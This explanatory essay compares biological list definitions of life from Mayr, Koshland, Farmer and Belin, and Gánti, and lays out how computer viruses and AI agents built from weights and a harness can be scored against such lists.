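# List and cluster definitions of life, and how AI agents score against them

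## Why biologists describe life by lists

Biology has no agreed definition of life. Textbooks usually describe living things by properties they typically share, such as growth, reproduction, evolution and metabolism (the chemical reactions by which an organism turns food or light into energy and new tissue). This is called a list definition, and it doesn't claim that each property is necessary or that all of them together are sufficient. Biologists wrote these lists mostly with plants, animals and microbes in mind, but the lists can also be used to test machines, including AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on computers.

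The biochemist Daniel Koshland told a story about a conference where eminent scientists tried to define life and debated whether an enzyme, a virus or a cell is alive. For hours, they proposed one-sentence definitions and found flaws in each. Then one of them suggested the ability to reproduce, and everyone agreed until someone pointed out that a single rabbit would not count as alive, though a male and female pair would. The University of Minnesota's *Definition of Life*, a chapter in an open biology textbook, still gives students the rabbit example. Koshland's own one-sentence definition described an organised unit that metabolises, defends itself against injury, responds to stimuli and can play at least one partner's part in reproduction. This definition includes a single rabbit but excludes a sterile mule, and Koshland thought it was too brief.

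### What a strict definition demands

The scientists in the story were looking for conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Every member of the category must meet each condition, and anything that meets them all is a member. Cleland and Chyba, in *Defining 'Life'* (2002), give the classic example: a bachelor is an unmarried human male. Even this definition has unclear cases. A two-year-old boy is unmarried, human and male, and adding "adult" leaves open the age at which adulthood begins.

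Strict definitions work in some fields. Chemists can identify gold by the number of protons in its nucleus, and geometers can stipulate what a triangle is. Someone could stipulate a definition of life too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* gives the hypothetical example of a rule that life means carbon-based things that reproduce. That would exclude every silicon machine, but it would give anyone who doubted the exclusion no reason to accept it.

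A strict definition of life fails if it excludes even one thing that is plainly alive or includes even one that is plainly lifeless. Definitions that rest on one property tend to run into both problems. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1990), an essay on organisms that people might one day design, states as a general rule that any single property is either so broad that many lifeless things have it or so specific that some living things lack it.

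A test based on reproduction would exclude mules, which are almost always sterile, though nobody doubts that they are alive. The philosopher Bedau (1998), in *Four Puzzles about Life*, adds neutered pets and the last surviving member of a species. A test based on energy use would include flames, which consume fuel and grow. It could also exclude dormant organisms. A seed can lie dormant for decades before it sprouts, and a tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can last more than ten years in a dried state without food or water, according to Scientific American's *Why Life Does Not Really Exist*. Order and growth also fail as tests, since crystals have both. Farmer and Belin considered growth for their own list but left it off because clouds, rust and garbage dumps grow, while many adult organisms do not.

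Evolution is a more serious candidate. NASA's working definition, which many origin-of-life researchers accept, describes life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. The mule fails this test too, because it has no offspring and so passes nothing on. A defender can reply that "life" refers to the evolving population and that a mule is a "living entity" within it. Cleland and Chyba answer that this distinction needs a justification other than saving the definition. They also ask how long a scientist on another planet would have to watch a specimen before concluding that it can evolve, though they grant that this practical difficulty does not refute the definition. The definition may also be too broad, since prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way, can undergo a kind of evolution, but few biologists call them alive.

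Biologists also disagree about whether viruses are alive. A virus has genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism and makes copies only inside a host cell, so whether someone counts it as living tends to depend on whether they put evolution or metabolism first. Abbott, a biologist, informally surveyed 40 colleagues at Lund University in Sweden and found them almost evenly split, as Abbott and Persson report in *The problem of defining life* (2026). The survey was small and covered only one university, but the respondents were professionals who know what viruses do, and more facts about viruses have not ended the disagreement.

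An obvious repair is to combine properties, but joining two conditions with "and" can only remove members from a category, and joining them with "or" can only add members. "Uses energy and can evolve" excludes the flame but also the mule, while "uses energy or can evolve" includes the mule but also the flame. This doesn't prove that every combination must fail, because the case against strict definitions rests on the failure of those tried so far. In 1998 Bedau wrote that no known set of conditions was both necessary and sufficient for life, and that has not changed much since. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions of up to three sentences from 68 researchers in biology, physics, computer science and engineering. The answers ranged widely, and the paper reports that no single definition has won universal acceptance. The respondents were chosen by hand,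 so the collection is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how many scientists hold each view.

### What a list does instead

A list definition does not require every item to hold in every case. A mule cannot reproduce but has most of the other typical properties, so its sterility is not a serious problem for the definition. A flame uses energy and spreads but has little else in common with an organism. Bedau points out that lifeless things can have any one of the hallmarks of life. Organisms are distinctive because they have such different properties together, which Bedau finds puzzling enough to suspect a common explanation. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, whose list Bedau treats as representative, also held that the combination separates the living from the inanimate.

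A list is usually enough for a textbook, because students need to tell organisms from other things in familiar cases and to learn what biology studies. The University of Minnesota chapter lists eight characteristics for students to use as a checklist, then applies them to a virus. The virus passes on order, response to stimuli and evolution, and partially passes on reproduction because it needs a host. It fails on cellular organisation, growth and development, energy processing and homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady). A reader learns more from these results than from "not alive" alone. The chapter adds that most biologists classify viruses as non-living, but the Lund survey did not find such a majority.

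The same chapter shows how easily a list becomes a strict definition. Near the start, it states that all living organisms share the eight characteristics and that only living organisms show all of them working together. Taken literally, these claims make the eight characteristics necessary and jointly sufficient for life. But the chapter later acknowledges that mules are clearly alive even though they cannot reproduce.

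Abbott and Persson find another fault in typical textbook lists. Energy use, growth, reproduction and homeostasis are properties of an individual organism, but only a population can undergo evolutionary adaptation, so nothing meets the whole list by itself. A population of hens can evolve, for example, but it does not develop from an embryo into an adult as a single hen does. Lists also differ from one another. Abbott and Persson gathered about thirty criteria from textbooks and research papers, some of them similar. Biologists have no accepted rule for how many criteria a thing must meet, or for whether metabolism should count more than movement. Farmer and Belin called their own list incomplete and imprecise.

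Cleland and Chyba have a deeper objection to such lists, and they name Koshland's specifically. Before chemists knew about molecules, people could only describe water as wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Another liquid might fit that description, and alchemists called nitric acid *aqua fortis*, "strong water". Molecular theory ended the confusion by identifying water as H₂O, which covers ice and steam as well as the liquid. Cleland and Chyba think that people who argue over lists of life's properties are in the same position as those early observers, and that the arguments will continue until biology has a comparable theory of living systems. They allow that no such theory may ever arrive, because life may not be a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature rather than only by human convention.

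The water argument is a strong objection to using a list to explain what life is, but a weaker one to using a list to recognise organisms, since people found water reliably enough for thousands of years without chemistry. However, they were looking for a familiar substance in familiar places, and machines are unfamiliar. All known life has a single origin, as Abbott and Persson note, so biologists cannot be sure which of its properties any life must have and which are accidents of Earth's history. A machine might therefore match most of a list but resemble organisms only superficially, as *aqua fortis* resembled water, or match little of it and still be alive in some way that a list modelled on cells would miss.

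### What an AI agent consists of

People ask whether a machine could be alive partly for ethical reasons. Some ethical views hold that only living things have a good of their own, meaning that events can go well or badly for them and not just for the people who use them. In Bedau's examples of intrinsic and borrowed purposes, a clam with a cracked shell needs the shell repaired for its own survival, whereas a thermostat serves only the purposes of whoever installed it. On these views, people could harm an AI agent only if it were alive. Other views treat sentience, the capacity to feel, as central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a starting position, that life may be a prerequisite for sentience and sentience a prerequisite for moral standing. Life would then be necessary for moral standing but not sufficient, which fits the fact that few people object to killing bacteria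 on a kitchen counter.

At the end of 2026, an AI agent is a trained model running inside software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set in training and determine how it responds to an input. On its own it keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so each call starts only from the text the software supplies. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, therefore describes an agent at time *t* by its weights, θ<sub>t</sub>, and the surrounding software, Σ<sub>t</sub>, and attributes the agent's behaviour to both.

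Engineers increasingly call that software the harness. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it must supply at least memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools, to act on the world outside the model. The harness runs in a loop in which it sends the model a prompt, the model proposes an action such as running a command, and the harness carries out the action and returns the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what working systems add, including spending limits, required human approval for some actions, monitoring, and error recovery. The paper also cites evidence from SWE-agent, a system for programming tasks, that a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can accomplish, so an agent's abilities depend on more than its weights.

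These parts don't have to run on the same machine. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which the harness that calls the company's model, Claude, runs separately from the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where the agent's code executes. A log records every model call, tool use and result, so engineers can reconstruct a whole run from it. The software runs on processors and storage in data centres, which use electricity and which people build and repair. Many agents can use the same set of weights at once.

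The division of labour between model and harness also changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that engineers build harnesses around assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could read, so engineers programmed the harness to clear that text and start afresh.

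*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* distinguishes the person who gives an agent its objective and authority from the operator who may approve its actions, watch it or take over. In Anthropic's service, customers set the task, tools and limits, and the company runs the agent. The paper warns against treating every human intervention as proof that a system is not an agent. Likewise, an agent's dependence on people does not by itself show that it is not alive, since biologists count a tapeworm as an animal even though it cannot live without its host.

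## The lists of Mayr, Koshland, and Farmer and Belin

Mayr published a list of eight hallmarks of living things in 1982. Farmer and Belin, a physicist and a lawyer, listed eight properties in 1990, and Koshland listed seven "pillars" in 2002. The lists overlap but had different purposes. Mayr was arguing that biology is more than a branch of physics. Koshland was looking for the principles by which any living system operates, and Farmer and Belin wanted criteria that could also fit organisms that people design.

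### Mayr's eight hallmarks

In his 1982 book *The Growth of Biological Thought*, quoted by the essayist Hunt, Mayr called attempts to define life "rather futile" because no special substance, object or force corresponds to life. He believed biologists could still describe the process of living, and he did so by contrasting organisms with lifeless matter.

The contrast was part of a dispute about the standing of biology. Physics had long set the standard for what counted as science, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford ranked biology not much higher than stamp collecting. In *Is Biology an autonomous Science?*, Mayr replied that organisms obey the laws of physics and chemistry but are organised in a way that physics lacks the concepts to describe. The essay also explains most of the hallmarks on the 1982 list. In short form, these are complex organisation, unique chemistry, quality, populations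 of unique individuals, a genetic program, common descent, natural selection and unpredictability.

Complex and adaptive organisation exists at every level of life, from the cell to the organ, the individual, the species and the ecosystem. Mayr admitted that galaxies and the weather are complex too, but thought organisms are on average several orders of magnitude more complex. One of his examples is the growth of a peacock's tail. This organisation lets organisms respond to stimuli, metabolise, grow and replicate, and feedback keeps their internal state steady. It therefore covers several properties that textbooks list separately.

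Organisms also contain a chemically unique set of macromolecules, very large molecules such as DNA. Mayr thought that macromolecules do not differ in principle from the smaller molecules of lifeless matter, but that their size and complexity give them extraordinary properties. His hallmark of quality concerns differences that he thought numbers could not express, such as those between organisms' genetic programs, each of which combines thousands of genes in a unique way. He also pointed to courtship displays and pheromones (chemical signals between animals), which differ in kind from one species to another. Geneticists now measure how much two genomes differ, so this item is more useful as a remark about what matters in biology than as a test for life.

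Mayr stressed the differences between members of a population. Chairs form a class because they all fit the same definition, but in a population of organisms, Mayr held, the variation is real and the average is only a statistical abstraction. Mountains and planets are also unique, but they consist of identical atoms and molecules, while organisms are unique down to their DNA.

Of Mayr's hallmarks, the genetic program comes closest to computing. All organisms have an evolved program that resides in DNA or, in some viruses, RNA. Mayr called behaviour teleonomic when a program directs it towards an end, as in the growth of an egg into an adult. Radioactive decay also has a regular outcome, but it is not teleonomic because only physical laws control it. Mayr wrote that nothing comparable to the genetic program exists in the inanimate world "except in man-made machines". In a passage circulated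 on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), he also considered an individual's purposive action, to the extent that it rests on the genetic code, no more and no less purposive than the actions of a suitably programmed computer.

Biologists group organisms by common descent, and an organism's genes carry the effects of natural selection on its ancestors. By contrast, Mayr said in an October 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Differences between living organisms and inanimate matter*, that it is irrelevant to physics whether an electron on Earth was once on Mars or in a helium atom. He called the snowshoe hare's feet, which keep it from sinking into snow, an adaptation because selection produced them. A pebble that grows smoother in a river does not become better adapted to the river bed. Mayr also separated two meanings of "evolution". A white star turns red through its own internal potential, but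 a species changes because selection favours some of its varied members and each generation supplies new variation.

The last hallmark is that living processes are especially unpredictable, because several causes usually act at once and different lineages can reach the same adaptation by different routes. Mayr thought forecasts were as uncertain in biology as in meteorology, so the weather shares this hallmark too.

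Mayr stated some of the hallmarks without exceptions, but he did not claim that each belongs only to life. He granted that weather systems are complex and unique, and that machines have programs. He thought the combination of hallmarks sets organisms apart. Hunt objects that the list is a definition despite Mayr's warning, and that Mayr never explained why a program in software should differ in kind from one in DNA. The first objection is only partly fair, because a description of known organisms becomes a definition only when someone uses it to decide new cases. The second is stronger, since Mayr compared genetic programs with those of machines.

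Mayr revised the list in *This Is Biology* (1997). Rollins College's teaching page *The Properties of Life* gives the new headings as evolved programs, chemical properties, regulatory mechanisms, organisation, teleonomic systems, limited order of magnitude (organisms come in a limited range of sizes), life cycle and open systems. Programs and teleonomic behaviour now have separate headings. Quality, unique individuals, common descent and unpredictability no longer have headings, and natural selection appears only in the word "evolved". Regulation and openness to the surroundings, which Mayr had earlier explained as aspects of complex organisation, now have their own headings.

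Mayr also named six capacities that lifeless things lack: evolution, self-replication, growth and differentiation, self-regulation, response to the environment, and change in genes and body. The 1997 version is closer to a textbook account of what an organism does. Mayr doesn't seem to have treated any version as final, and told the interviewer that year that he could not recite his list of differences "off the top of my head". The scores for AI agents in the following sections use only the 1982 list, which Bedau describes as representative and influential, because scoring both versions would count several ideas twice.

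### Koshland's seven pillars

Koshland's seven pillars are program, improvisation, compartmentalization, energy, regeneration, adaptability and seclusion. Their initials spell PICERAS, the name he joked he would have given a goddess of life in ancient Greece. The pillars are principles of thermodynamics, which deals with energy, and of kinetics, which deals with the speed of reactions. Koshland thought that the search for life beyond Earth and attempts to recreate life artificially both needed an account of how life works that did not depend on the mechanisms found on Earth.

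Koshland defines a program as an organised plan of a system's ingredients and how they interact over time. On Earth, DNA holds the plan and passes from one generation to the next with small changes.

In Koshland's list, improvisation and adaptability both concern change. Improvisation changes the program itself. If a warm period gives way to an ice age, for example, the old program may no longer work well, and mutation and selection can produce a better one over many generations. Adaptability is a response that the program already contains, such as immediately pulling a hand out of a fire. Koshland's other examples include the hunger that makes an animal seek food and the calluses that form on bare feet after long walks. He granted that adaptability could arguably include improvisation, but he kept them separate because different mechanisms handle them on Earth, and he expected the same of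 any other living system.

Compartmentalization and seclusion both keep chemicals apart, but at different scales. Compartmentalization encloses the whole organism in a membrane or skin, and larger organisms are also divided into organs and cells. The enclosure keeps out harmful chemicals and keeps the ingredients concentrated enough to react. Koshland pointed out that diluting a cell's contents kills it, even though each chemical remains just as active.

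Seclusion keeps the chemicals in one series of reactions inside a cell from getting caught up in another. Without it, a cell with an intact membrane could still fail because its reactions interfered with one another. Thousands of reactions take place in a cell's tiny volume, and enzymes, the proteins that speed them up, keep them separate because each enzyme works only on particular molecules. Koshland compared this to the insulation that stops an electric wire from short-circuiting. Feedback signals can cross the separation, but only through channels that exist for them.

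Koshland argued that life needs energy because it involves movement, both of chemicals and of bodies. A system with net movement cannot be in equilibrium, so it needs a continuous supply of energy, which on Earth comes mainly from the Sun. Organisms recycle much of their material, such as carbon dioxide, but they still need fresh energy.

Regeneration makes up for wear. A heart that beats 60 times a minute beats more than two billion times in seventy years. (Koshland gave a total of about 92 million because he didn't multiply by the 24 hours in a day.) The muscle lasts because the body keeps replacing its proteins. This replacement is slightly imperfect, so organisms age. Koshland regarded reproduction as the remedy, because when a bacterium divides or a child is born, the new organism starts over.

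Reproduction therefore has no pillar of its own. Koshland imagined an organism that repaired itself so well that it never aged and didn't need offspring. But it would have to find another way to improvise, because improvisation by mutation depends on new generations.

Koshland made a stronger claim for his list than Mayr did for his. He thought the seven principles seemed necessary for a living system, but that other mechanisms might carry them out. For example, he suggested that a council of wise people could deliberately change the human program instead of leaving it to natural selection. He did not recommend this, but he evidently did not think improvisation required blind mutation.

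Koshland did not claim that the seven pillars together are enough for life. Even the claim that each is necessary has a problem, because improvisation means changing the genetic program by mutation and selection, which a population can do but a single rabbit cannot. The pillar therefore raises the same problem as Koshland's own story about the rabbit, unless it applies to the species rather than the individual.

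### Farmer and Belin's eight properties

Farmer and Belin wrote their essay for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where the participants' work might lead in fifty to a hundred years. They predicted that within that time people would design organisms that could reproduce and evolve. To explain how such organisms could be alive, they needed criteria that did not depend on what an organism is made of. They compared the task to recognising life on another planet.

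The first property on Farmer and Belin's list is that life is a pattern in space and time rather than a specific material object. Most of a person's cells are replaced many times, but the pattern continues. The second is self-reproduction, either by the organism itself or by related organisms, which allows for mules. Third, living things store a description of themselves. In known organisms, DNA holds this description, and the cell's protein and RNA machinery interprets it. The fourth property is metabolism, which converts matter and energy from the environment into the organism's own pattern and activities, although viruses rely on their hosts for this.

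An organism also has what Farmer and Belin call functional interactions with its environment. It can respond to or anticipate changes, and it controls its internal conditions. Its parts depend on one another, so breaking an organism in two often kills it, while breaking a rock only makes two smaller rocks. It is stable, keeping its form and function despite small disturbances. Finally, living things can evolve, which Farmer and Belin describe as a property of a lineage, not an individual.

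Farmer and Belin left out growth as too unspecific. They also left out purpose, although the biologist Jacques Monod had included teleonomic, or "purposeful", behaviour among the three qualities by which he defined life. They thought Monod's was perhaps the best discussion of the subject, but found purpose as difficult to define as life itself. Mayr had tried to avoid that difficulty by explaining purpose through the genetic program.

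Farmer and Belin made the weakest claims for their list. They called it incomplete and imprecise, said it showed how poorly people understood life, and hoped that research on artificial life would lead to a sharper definition. They still tested computer viruses against it.

The computer scientist Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life*, criticises lists of this kind, citing Farmer and Belin's as an example. Dorin raises the problem of mules again, but their wording already allows for it, since it only requires that related organisms reproduce and that the lineage evolve.

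Dorin has a better argument about a cell that forms by pure chance. It would have no ancestors, but if its present state were comparable to an ordinary cell's, people would have to consider it alive. The first living thing had no living parent, so it must have arisen in some similar way. This argument is more damaging to Mayr's historical hallmarks, since a chance cell would share no ancestry with other organisms and natural selection would not have shaped it. Mayr could reply that he was describing the organisms that exist, not every possible organism.

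Dorin also doubts that life needs a stored description of itself. Such a description helps with reproduction, development and regeneration, but a living form might hold together through the interaction of its parts alone. A stored description is still typical of life, because every familiar organism has one in its DNA or RNA.

### How the items correspond

The table places similar items in the same row. C marks an item that its author explains mainly through chemistry, and H marks one that refers to the history of life on Earth. Brackets mark a topic that an author covers under another item.

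| Topic | Mayr, 1982 | Koshland, 2002 | Farmer and Belin, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan | Evolved genetic program and teleonomic activity (H) | Program | Stored self-representation |
| Evolutionary change | Product of natural selection (H) | Improvisation | Ability to evolve |
| Energy and materials | [complex organisation] | Energy | Metabolism |
| Response to surroundings | [complex organisation] | Adaptability | Functional interactions with the environment |
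| Reproduction | [complex organisation] | [regeneration] | Self-reproduction |
| Relations between parts | Complex and adaptive organisation | – | Interdependence of parts |
| Staying intact | [complex organisation] | Regeneration (C) | Stability under perturbations |
| Ancestry | Common descent (H) | – | [ability to evolve] |
| Special molecules | Unique macromolecules (C) | – | – |
| Variation | Populations of unique individuals | – | – |
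| Quality | Predominantly qualitative phenomena | – | – |
| Unpredictability | Especially unpredictable processes | – | – |
| Enclosure | – | Compartmentalization (C) | – |
| Separate reactions | – | Seclusion (C) | – |
| Form over material | – | – | Pattern in spacetime |

Only a stored plan and evolutionary change have their own item on all three lists. Energy use, response to surroundings and reproduction also appear on all three if the bracketed entries are counted. Some matches are loose. For example, Koshland's regeneration repairs damage from an organism's own activity, whereas Farmer and Belin's stability is resistance to disturbance, and a thing could have one without the other. Seven items, four of them Mayr's, have no clear counterpart.

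Mayr's list is also the one most closely tied to life on Earth, with marks on four of its eight items. As Koshland explains them, three of his seven pillars depend on chemistry because they concern reactions that would slow down, wear out or interfere with one another. His energy pillar has no mark because any working system, including a steam engine, needs a supply of energy. His program pillar is a closer case because it is a plan of ingredients and their interactions, but it has no mark because he treated DNA as only the way Earth's organisms carry that plan. None of Farmer and Belin's items has a mark. Farmer and Belin mention DNA only as an example, and a lineage need not have begun on Earth.

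### Do the lists assume their own answer?

Bedau argues in *What is Life?* that every list of life's hallmarks expresses some preconceptions about life. The list's author must have used some criterion to decide which examples to include, and readers can ask where that criterion came from and why they should trust it. If the author already had to know what was alive, the list cannot settle what life is.

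Farmer and Belin rejected growth as a criterion partly because rust and garbage dumps grow, an objection that assumes rust and garbage dumps are not alive. They acknowledge relying on what people intuitively feel to be alive. Their clause about related organisms likewise assumes that a mule is alive.

The authors' fields also influenced their lists. Mayr, who studied evolution, included populations and ancestry, and the biochemist Koshland included the specificity of enzymes. Farmer worked on complex systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and his list with Belin starts with patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that textbook lists differ with their authors' interests, and a 2021 article, also called *What is life?*, makes a similar point about definitions and their authors' research.

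The philosopher John Dupré (2025) questions an assumption that such lists tend to share, that life consists of separate things. He sees life as a set of deeply intertwined processes. People can count storms, but no one can say exactly where a storm begins or ends, because its air keeps interacting with the air around it. If organisms are like storms, choosing what to score involves a judgement that the list doesn't supply.

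People who write lists separately often include the same things, so a defender can reply that the lists are not arbitrary. Bedau agrees that most lists overlap substantially, and gives the theoretical biologist Tibor Gánti's as an illustration. Gánti proposed five criteria that every living individual must meet: being an indivisible whole, metabolism, inherent stability, a system that carries information, and flexible control. He added three that a population needs to last but an individual may lack: growth and reproduction, the ability to evolve, and mortality. Almost all of these criteria appear in Farmer and Belin, who treat the ability to die as one sign that an organism's parts depend on each other. Because Gánti requires reproduction only of populations, sterile animals need no special exception.

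Fernau, Braun and Dabrock (2020), in *What is (synthetic) life?*, interviewed 20 researchers in Germany who work in synthetic biology, a field that tries to build new biological systems. Almost half described life by a list of properties, often the same ones, including metabolism, energy supply, information transfer, growth, reproduction and interaction with the environment. They treated the list as a starting point for experiments and expected to revise it. One researcher estimated that a metabolic network built in the laboratory amounted to "twenty percent of life".

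Some of the researchers who used lists thought they could draw a line between living and non-living things by defining stages, while others doubted that a clear boundary exists. Those who did not use lists described life as a continuous process that no one can define, a general principle that science has yet to discover, or a matter of subjective judgement. Fernau and colleagues found some of their participants through recommendations, so the sample may share habits of thought that are less common elsewhere.

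Agreement about the items makes it unlikely that each author simply invented them, but people who learned biology from similar textbooks and similar organisms could share the same mistaken preconceptions. Such preconceptions matter more for AI agents than for familiar organisms. The three lists also differ from the start in how they treat machines, since Mayr chose his hallmarks to separate organisms from inanimate matter, while Farmer and Belin chose theirs expecting that some artificial things would be alive.

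## How to score a machine against a list

Farmer and Belin tested their list on existing computer viruses. A virus is a short piece of code that copies itself into a larger program when it runs. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, gives a typical length of 200 to 4,000 bytes. Many early viruses spread on floppy disks that people moved between computers.

### Computer viruses as a test case

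Farmer and Belin found that computer viruses had most of the eight properties. A virus is a pattern of magnetic or electronic states, not a particular disk or chip. It copies itself to other computers, and its code is also a stored description of itself. It detects changes in the computer and responds in ways that help it spread. Its parts depend on one another, since erasing a single instruction can disable it.

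A computer virus has no metabolism of its own, so Farmer and Belin treated the computer as supplying one. The virus directs the computer's electricity to change the contents of a disk or memory, which lets it preserve its form and respond to its surroundings. They compared this to a biological virus's reliance on its host.

Farmer and Belin were less sure about computer viruses' stability and ability to evolve. The computer also helps with stability, because small amounts of electrical noise don't affect digital hardware. But large electrical disturbances destroyed many viruses, and Farmer and Belin thought a truly robust virus might also survive some changes to its own program. Viruses had evolved in clear lineages, but human programmers had made most of the changes. Random changes to the code almost always broke it, although a few viruses could alter themselves to suit a new environment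 or avoid detection. Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were less fully alive than biological ones.

Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, scored computer viruses on almost the same list and concluded that they were not alive. He agreed that their code is a stored self-description, that they interact with their surroundings, and that their parts depend on one another. But he pointed out that, unlike an organism, a virus cut into pieces will work again once someone reassembles it.

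Spafford was stricter about reproduction and metabolism. The computer does the copying when a virus seems to reproduce. He compared the virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. People could build the machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but nobody would say that the blueprints had reproduced themselves. The computer also uses the energy, and Spafford argued that it would use the same amount if it were running a game or no program at all. That comparison is out of date because modern processors draw more power when they are busy, but the computer, rather than the virus, still uses that power.

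Spafford scored viruses more generously on stability than Farmer and Belin did, because the scorers had different disturbances in mind. Spafford noted that viruses ran on many kinds of machine and coped with full disks and other errors, while Farmer and Belin had been thinking of electrical disturbances and damage to the code. Spafford also added growth, which Farmer and Belin had rejected. He counted it as met because the number of infected systems was roughly doubling each year, though this was growth of the population rather than of any single virus.

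Farmer, Belin and Spafford agreed on how the viruses worked, and all three knew that programmers made most of the changes in them. Farmer and Belin treated this as a reason to doubt that the viruses evolved, while Spafford treated it as a failure.

### Four choices that a list leaves open

Much of the disagreement comes from what the scorer counts as the virus. A single copy can have parts that depend on one another, but only a family of copies can evolve. Farmer and Belin switched between the two depending on the item, which is reasonable if the scorer makes the switch clear. The result also depends on the boundary of the unit of scoring, the thing that receives the mark. Code alone needs an outside processor, but a unit that includes the computer already has one. Spafford saw a difficulty here, because calling viruses alive would imply that some part of the surrounding computers, programs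 or operating systems was alive too.

Biologists face the same question of which unit to score when they consider real viruses. Korthof's 2003 review of Gánti's *The Principles of Life* describes Claudiu Bandea's 1983 argument that the particle outside a cell is only one phase of a virus, and that the mature phase is inside the host, where the virus shows metabolism, growth and reproduction. A file of AI weights on a disk is a little like the particle, since it does nothing until a computer runs it. For AI agents, the unit can be the weights file, one running agent, or a lineage of models in which later ones derive from earlier ones.

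A scorer must also decide how literally to take each property. A strict reading follows the author's explanation, including the physical process it describes, while a functional reading accepts any material or process that fills the same role. For example, Koshland's seclusion strictly means that enzymes keep chemical reactions from interfering with one another, but functionally it could mean any arrangement that keeps one process from disrupting another.

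Functionalism about life supports the functional reading. It holds that being alive consists in having the right network of processes, whatever the network is made of. Bedau quotes Christopher Langton, a founder of artificial-life research, who called life "a property of form, not matter". Bedau finds it hard to deny that metabolism, information processing and self-reproduction could occur in many materials, but he adds that functionalism doesn't settle which processes matter. The functional reading also risks being too permissive, because almost anything can fill a loosely described role. A toaster, for example, meets an "energy" criterion that only requires needing a power supply. A functional reading therefore has to keep the role that the list's author gave each property. Regeneration, for instance, has to replace what the system's own activity wears out.

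Outside support is harder to judge. A scorer who allowed no dependence on other things would have to fail animals on metabolism because they eat, while one who allowed every kind would have to count Spafford's blueprints as reproducing. A useful test is whether the unit carries out the process itself, even if the ingredients come from outside. A cow needs grass but digests it itself, whereas a virus needs a cell to make its parts. A scorer who accepts borrowed metabolism in a biological virus would need some other reason to reject it in software, such as a requirement that metabolism be chemical.

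Finally, a list might require a machine to have a property now, or only to be capable of having it. Gánti's criteria help with part of this. Every living individual must meet his five "real" criteria, while only a population needs the three he called "potential". The word "potential" here does not mean that a machine gets credit for what a future machine might do.

Gánti also used four classes where most people use two. A thing can be alive, dormant, dead, or of a kind that never lives. He classed a seed as dormant because it has no active metabolism but can start one under the right conditions. Viruses meet the potential criterion of being able to evolve, but Gánti held that they are not alive because they have no metabolism of their own. On this view, things that evolve and things that live are overlapping groups. Korthof applies the same reasoning to digital creatures and concludes that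 they evolve without being alive.

Claims about what machines could do need more caution. Farmer and Belin mentioned VENUS, a simulation in which small programs mutate and need resources from the memory around them to run. Simple self-copying programs appeared in it without anyone writing them. VENUS showed that programs could evolve in a specially built environment, but the viruses then spreading on floppy disks did not run in one. Spafford thought a virus that evolved was conceivable but would probably be larger than the operating systems it had to infect.

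### The three marks

The following sections score AI agents using the same set of these choices throughout. Each item gets one mark for the strict reading and one for the functional reading, and each mark is listed with the unit that earns it. Properties of individuals are assigned to the weights file or the running agent, and properties of populations to the lineage. Only things that existing systems have done count, so a design that nobody has built earns nothing. An agent that someone has switched off still gets credit for the abilities it showed while running, much as a seed is not dead.

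The table defines the three marks and applies them to one item, Farmer and Belin's metabolism.

| Mark | When it applies | Example: metabolism |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The unit does what the item describes | A bacterium turns food into energy and its own material |
| Met with outside support | People, machines or a host supply part of what the item requires | A biological virus uses a cell's metabolism, and a computer virus uses a computer's electricity |
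| Not met | The unit does not do it, even with support | A computer virus's code, printed on paper, uses no energy |

Farmer and Belin drew the opposite conclusion from Spafford about computer viruses, but all three accepted the same facts, which fit the mark "met with outside support". The computer virus gets this mark on both readings, because Farmer and Belin did not require metabolism to be chemical. Gánti did, so a strict reading of his criterion would give "not met".

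Scorers who can answer only "yes" or "no" have to leave out some detail. Abbott and Persson scored 32 things, from zebrafish to snowflakes, against their list of about thirty criteria. One question was whether a red blood cell has genetic control of its development. They had to choose between yes, because genes direct the cell as it matures, and no, because the mature human cell contains no genes. Red blood cells and sperm met 14 or 15 criteria and viruses met 12 or 13, so a few such choices could change which group scored higher.

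Scorers still need judgement when they use a third mark, "met with outside support". It applies both to a parasite that gets a few nutrients ready-made from its host and to a program for which people do nearly all the work, so it is only informative if the scorer also explains who supplies what.

### Looking for one genuine property

In Tierra, software by the evolutionary biologist Thomas Ray, programs copy themselves, mutate and evolve in a computer's memory. According to Bedau, Ray thinks Tierra is literally alive. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology* (1993), Ray admits that his personal list of criteria for life has only two items, self-replication and open-ended evolution, and attributes this to professional bias.

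Ray came to doubt that list by imagining a machine with conscious intelligence that could join a debate about life as an equal. It would have neither property on it, but he did not feel he could deny that the process inside the machine was alive. He therefore proposed listing many properties unique to life, such as self-replication, evolution, flocking and consciousness, and asking whether a system has a "genuine" instance of any of them. Present AI models can argue competently in such a debate, but this does not show that they are conscious, as Ray's machine was.

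This approach depends on the listed properties being unique to life. If a machine has one of them, people can conclude either that the machine is alive or that the property was never unique to life. Ray probably would not have minded, since he thought that whether to call such a system living was a question of words. He cared more about whether the property was genuine, and that question applies to every item on any list.

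Many people doubt that anything in a computer could be alive. They argue that simulated life is not alive, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Ray replied by distinguishing simulation, in which data represent something else, such as a population of mosquitoes, from what he called instantiation, in which they do not. Tierra's programs do not represent organisms elsewhere, and when one copies itself, the memory contains another copy. The effects can also reach outside the computer. Farmer and Belin describe a self-copying program that brought computing at many major universities and national laboratories to a standstill in 1988.

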